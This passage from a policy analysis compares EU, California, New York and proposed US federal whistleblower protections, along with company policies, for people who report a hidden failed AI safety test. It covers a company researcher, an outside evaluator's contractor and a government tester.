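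People can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The Commission's AI Office opened its own whistleblowing channel in November 2025. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call it the first in the world to specialise in AI, though two of the four authors advised on the channel. Going public is protected only if earlier reports produced no adequate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

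The burden of proof favours employees more than it does in California. A person has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm, and the employer must then prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. The person needs reasonable grounds to believe the report was true. If the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, they are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

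A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Every country must offer compensation and some form of interim relief, but national law sets the deadline for suing and most of the remedies, so the same dismissal could lead to quite different outcomes in Dublin and Paris.

The researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but would struggle to enforce European rights against an American employer. A researcher at the same company's Dublin office would have full protection. The contractor would too, if the evaluator was based in the EU. The ban on retaliation covers cancelling a contract for services, but it is less clear whether the ban would stop an AI company from withdrawing access it had granted voluntarily, which is the main threat to an evaluator. The Directive also covers national officials, but AI Office staff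 come mostly under the EU's separate rules for its own employees.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. Employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which in some ways protects them better than SB 53. The state law covers independent contractors as well as employees. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law, and LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person is enough.

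Employees in New York generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. They can skip this step in some cases, such as when they reasonably fear that the employer would destroy evidence. They have two years to sue. A court can order reinstatement, back pay and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

If the company in the example were in New York, its researcher would be protected without having to estimate casualties. The contractor would be protected from retaliation by the evaluator that hired them, but probably not from retaliation by the AI company. The law doesn't help the CAISI tester.

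### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any private employer. The House version, H.R. 3460, contains the same ban on retaliation, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The ban would protect people who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may pose a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to people's health or safety.

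*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this broad definition of danger is the bill's main strength, because many serious AI risks are not yet illegal. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Federal protections for government employees have used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, so courts already know how to apply it.

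The words "failure to appropriately respond" are new, however. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete them, arguing that employees would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. This may overstate the burden, because the bill also protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is a violation. A problem that could matter more is that the bill, read literally, might not protect the first person to notice a danger and tell a manager, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

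The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, and people inside the company with the power to act. It would not protect reports to the press or to an outside evaluator. Gitau and colleagues point out that it covers violations of federal law but not state law, so a researcher who reported only a breach of SB 53 would be protected only if the report fit another category in the bill.

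Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department, following the same procedure as aviation workers and with the same two-step burden of proof as in SB 53. After 180 days without a final decision, the employee could take the case to federal court for a jury trial. The bill allows six years to bring the court case, or three years from when the person learned the important facts, with a limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever of the first two deadlines is later. That wording is not in the bill, but the ten-year limit would have no purpose if six years were always the maximum.

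These long periods could mislead someone who has just lost a job. The bill sets no separate deadline for the complaint to the Labor Department, and the aviation procedure allows only 90 days. Since the complaint must come before a lawsuit, an employee who waited six months to find a lawyer might lose the right to sue.

An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. Employment contracts could not waive these rights or require private arbitration. Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department can also order a company to reinstate someone once it finds reasonable cause, even while the company is still contesting the case. This would be valuable protection for safety staff, but the department almost never upholds complaints under the laws it already enforces.

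### Where the federal proposals stand

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its labour committee on the day the bill was introduced, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no activity since then. In June 2026 its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that they submitted amendment 6115 on 24 June and that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators could take it up later but had neither approved nor rejected it.

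By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment. The amendment covers contractors, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as an improvement on the original bill, but that bill, S. 1792, already covers them.

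The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) puts whistleblower protections in the same part as its rules on transparency and independent verification. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published it in June. Roll Call reports that it would also override state AI laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws and would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

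Congress could leave some employees worse off by overriding state laws, even if it added federal protection at the same time. If it overrode SB 53's rules on safety plans and false statements, California employees could no longer report breaches of them. The effect would depend largely on whether the federal law left state employment law in place.

Other bills circulating that month included Senator Kennedy's planned bill to require an AI "kill switch", Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and Senator Hawley's safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none had a date for a vote. It is unclear whether any would protect people who report dangers.

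### How the three people fare

The table shows whether each law would protect the three people if they reported the hidden test result to an authority the law recognises.

| Law | Company researcher | Contractor at outside evaluator | Government tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, including SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| EU Directive, for people working in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes for national officials |
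| New York's general law | Yes | Against the evaluator only | No |
| S. 1792, if Congress passes it | Yes | Against the evaluator only | No |
| Existing law for US federal employees | No | No | Yes |

The contractor has the weakest protection in the United States. Gitau and colleagues explain that S. 1792 would not fix this because it bans retaliation by an employer, which it defines as whoever pays the person, and the AI company does not pay the evaluator's staff. The company could refuse to work with the contractor again, and the evaluator might then have no work to offer them. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and applying the ban to any organisation that can influence that person's work through a contract. Similarly, Congress already protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing,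 although they don't work for the government directly.

The government tester can rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the Act deals mainly with wrongdoing inside the government, so its protection may be less certain when a private company is the wrongdoer. Non-disclosure agreements are another concern. In September 2026, the Trump administration was considering a big expansion of their use at federal agencies, according to *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026). Virginia Democrats proposed that bill in response. Neither the Act nor the bill would stop the government from moving the tester's whole unit elsewhere for some other stated reason.

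Whether the three people are protected depends as much on whom they tell as on who they are. If the researcher told METR instead of the Attorney General, neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 would protect the disclosure, because neither includes outside evaluators in its list of recipients. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni say that OpenAI dismissed them over their contacts with outside safety organisations. Even if they are right, those contacts alone would probably not be protected. Their earlier campaign inside the company might be, if they had reasonable cause to believe that hiding a model's reasoning created a catastrophic risk.

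### What AI companies promise

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors quarterly. LawAI warns that companies may often be able to work out who reported, especially if only a small group can report this way, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

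OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report breaches to the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns. Google's code of conduct bans retaliation in general terms but has no special rules for AI safety.

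The AI Act's code of practice goes further than most of these policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not. Signatories commit not to punish workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. The code is voluntary, and a promise to the Commission does not necessarily give an employee the right to sue.

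Complaints about top management are the hardest for a company to handle fairly. Under SB 53, a director or officer whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing does not receive the quarterly report of that complaint, but the law does not specify who should investigate the complaint. If it is about the chief executive, the investigator may well be a company lawyer the chief executive can dismiss. LawAI notes that in-house lawyers owe their duty to the company, which could deter people from coming forward. Anthropic's policy directed complaints about the responsible executive to board members, and OpenAI has a board-level Safety and Security Committee.

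A board can hire an outside law firm, but the firm would still work for the company. The EU Directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up on reports, but that person or department can be part of the same company. None of these arrangements is as independent as the outside oversight the regulator ordered at the Millstone nuclear plant.

Karl Koch, Gitau and Sayidali's co-author, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Publication would let outsiders compare the rules, but not how companies apply them. A company could help show how it applies its rules by publishing how many reports it received each year, how many were about executives, and how many of the people who made reports still worked there two years later.

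### How the designs compare with the evidence

The evidence on court rulings against retaliatory firing suggests that the size of the penalty matters, since state statutes reduced injuries more where employers faced larger penalties. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or up to $5 million for the same company. Lawsuits could cost a company much more than the current fine, but only if employees are willing to bring them.

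Double back pay under S. 1792 could punish an AI company very little if courts did not count equity as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures of about $557,000 in median yearly pay for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If equity were excluded, double back pay for a year out of work would come to between about $480,000 and $620,000. That is roughly what the engineer had lost in total, so the doubling would mainly make up for the missing shares. Courts might award the value of lost shares separately, but the case law is unsettled. The bill also offers no help to employees on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs.

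SB 53's temporary court orders come closest to keeping people in their jobs. At Millstone, a review board checked dismissals before they took effect, but none of the AI laws requires a similar review. A court order usually comes after the employee has already lost access to the building and the test results. Researchers have not measured how often such orders keep whistleblowers employed. Colleagues might also exclude a reinstated safety researcher from meetings.

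All these laws rely on confidentiality or anonymity, which protect little when only a few people know about a test. None relies on deniability, which increased reports of harassment in Bangladesh. Random inspections could add some deniability. The AI Office could choose models at random when it uses its power to evaluate them, but no law requires this.

The laws also fall between the two kinds of protection tested in the Hamburg experiment, one covering any report and the other only confirmed reports. Their reasonable-belief standard protects an honest researcher who turns out to be wrong and excludes someone who invents a danger. This standard seems better suited to AI than either version in the experiment, but nobody has tested it against them.

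From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make. The summaries will help show whether people use the law. To learn whether those employees kept their jobs, the state would also have to track what happens to them.

### Employers' objections

AI companies worry most about trade secrets. An employee could copy the design of an unreleased model, call it evidence of a danger and take it to a rival. The laws limit this risk by protecting disclosures to authorities and people inside the company, and S. 1792 protects only "lawful" acts. That word could leave honest employees unprotected, because a company might argue that copying any confidential document was unlawful. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to the government, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who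 reported a danger that broke no law could therefore be protected from dismissal but still be sued for revealing trade secrets. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to the dangers that S. 1792 covers.

The security objection is stronger for public disclosures. A detailed account of how a model helps to make a biological weapon could help someone make one. Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or if the danger is imminent and serious, with an exception for classified information. That exception would not be enough, because a private company's test results are usually not classified, even when they are dangerous. A better rule would protect a public statement that the company had hidden a failed test, but not the release of details that an attacker could use. Even a report to the government carries some risk if the agency cannot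 store it safely or understand it. LawAI recommends that California's agencies get access to specialists.

Employers also fear that people will misuse the protection to keep jobs they deserve to lose. In the Hamburg experiment, unproductive employees did this when any report protected them. The AI laws let a company dismiss someone for unrelated reasons, but it has to prove those reasons to a high standard, and some companies will prefer to keep or pay off a poorly performing employee. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does for some claims. But some safety researchers raise concerns so often that any dismissal would fall within 90 days of a report and be presumed retaliatory.

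This does not make the presumption wrong for safety staff, since the company can rebut it with performance reviews or evidence of how it treated others. But it would work better if it applied only when someone raised a new danger or reported a known one to someone more senior. Reporting routine test results would then not trigger it, but it would still fully apply to the researcher who went over a manager's head about the hidden test.
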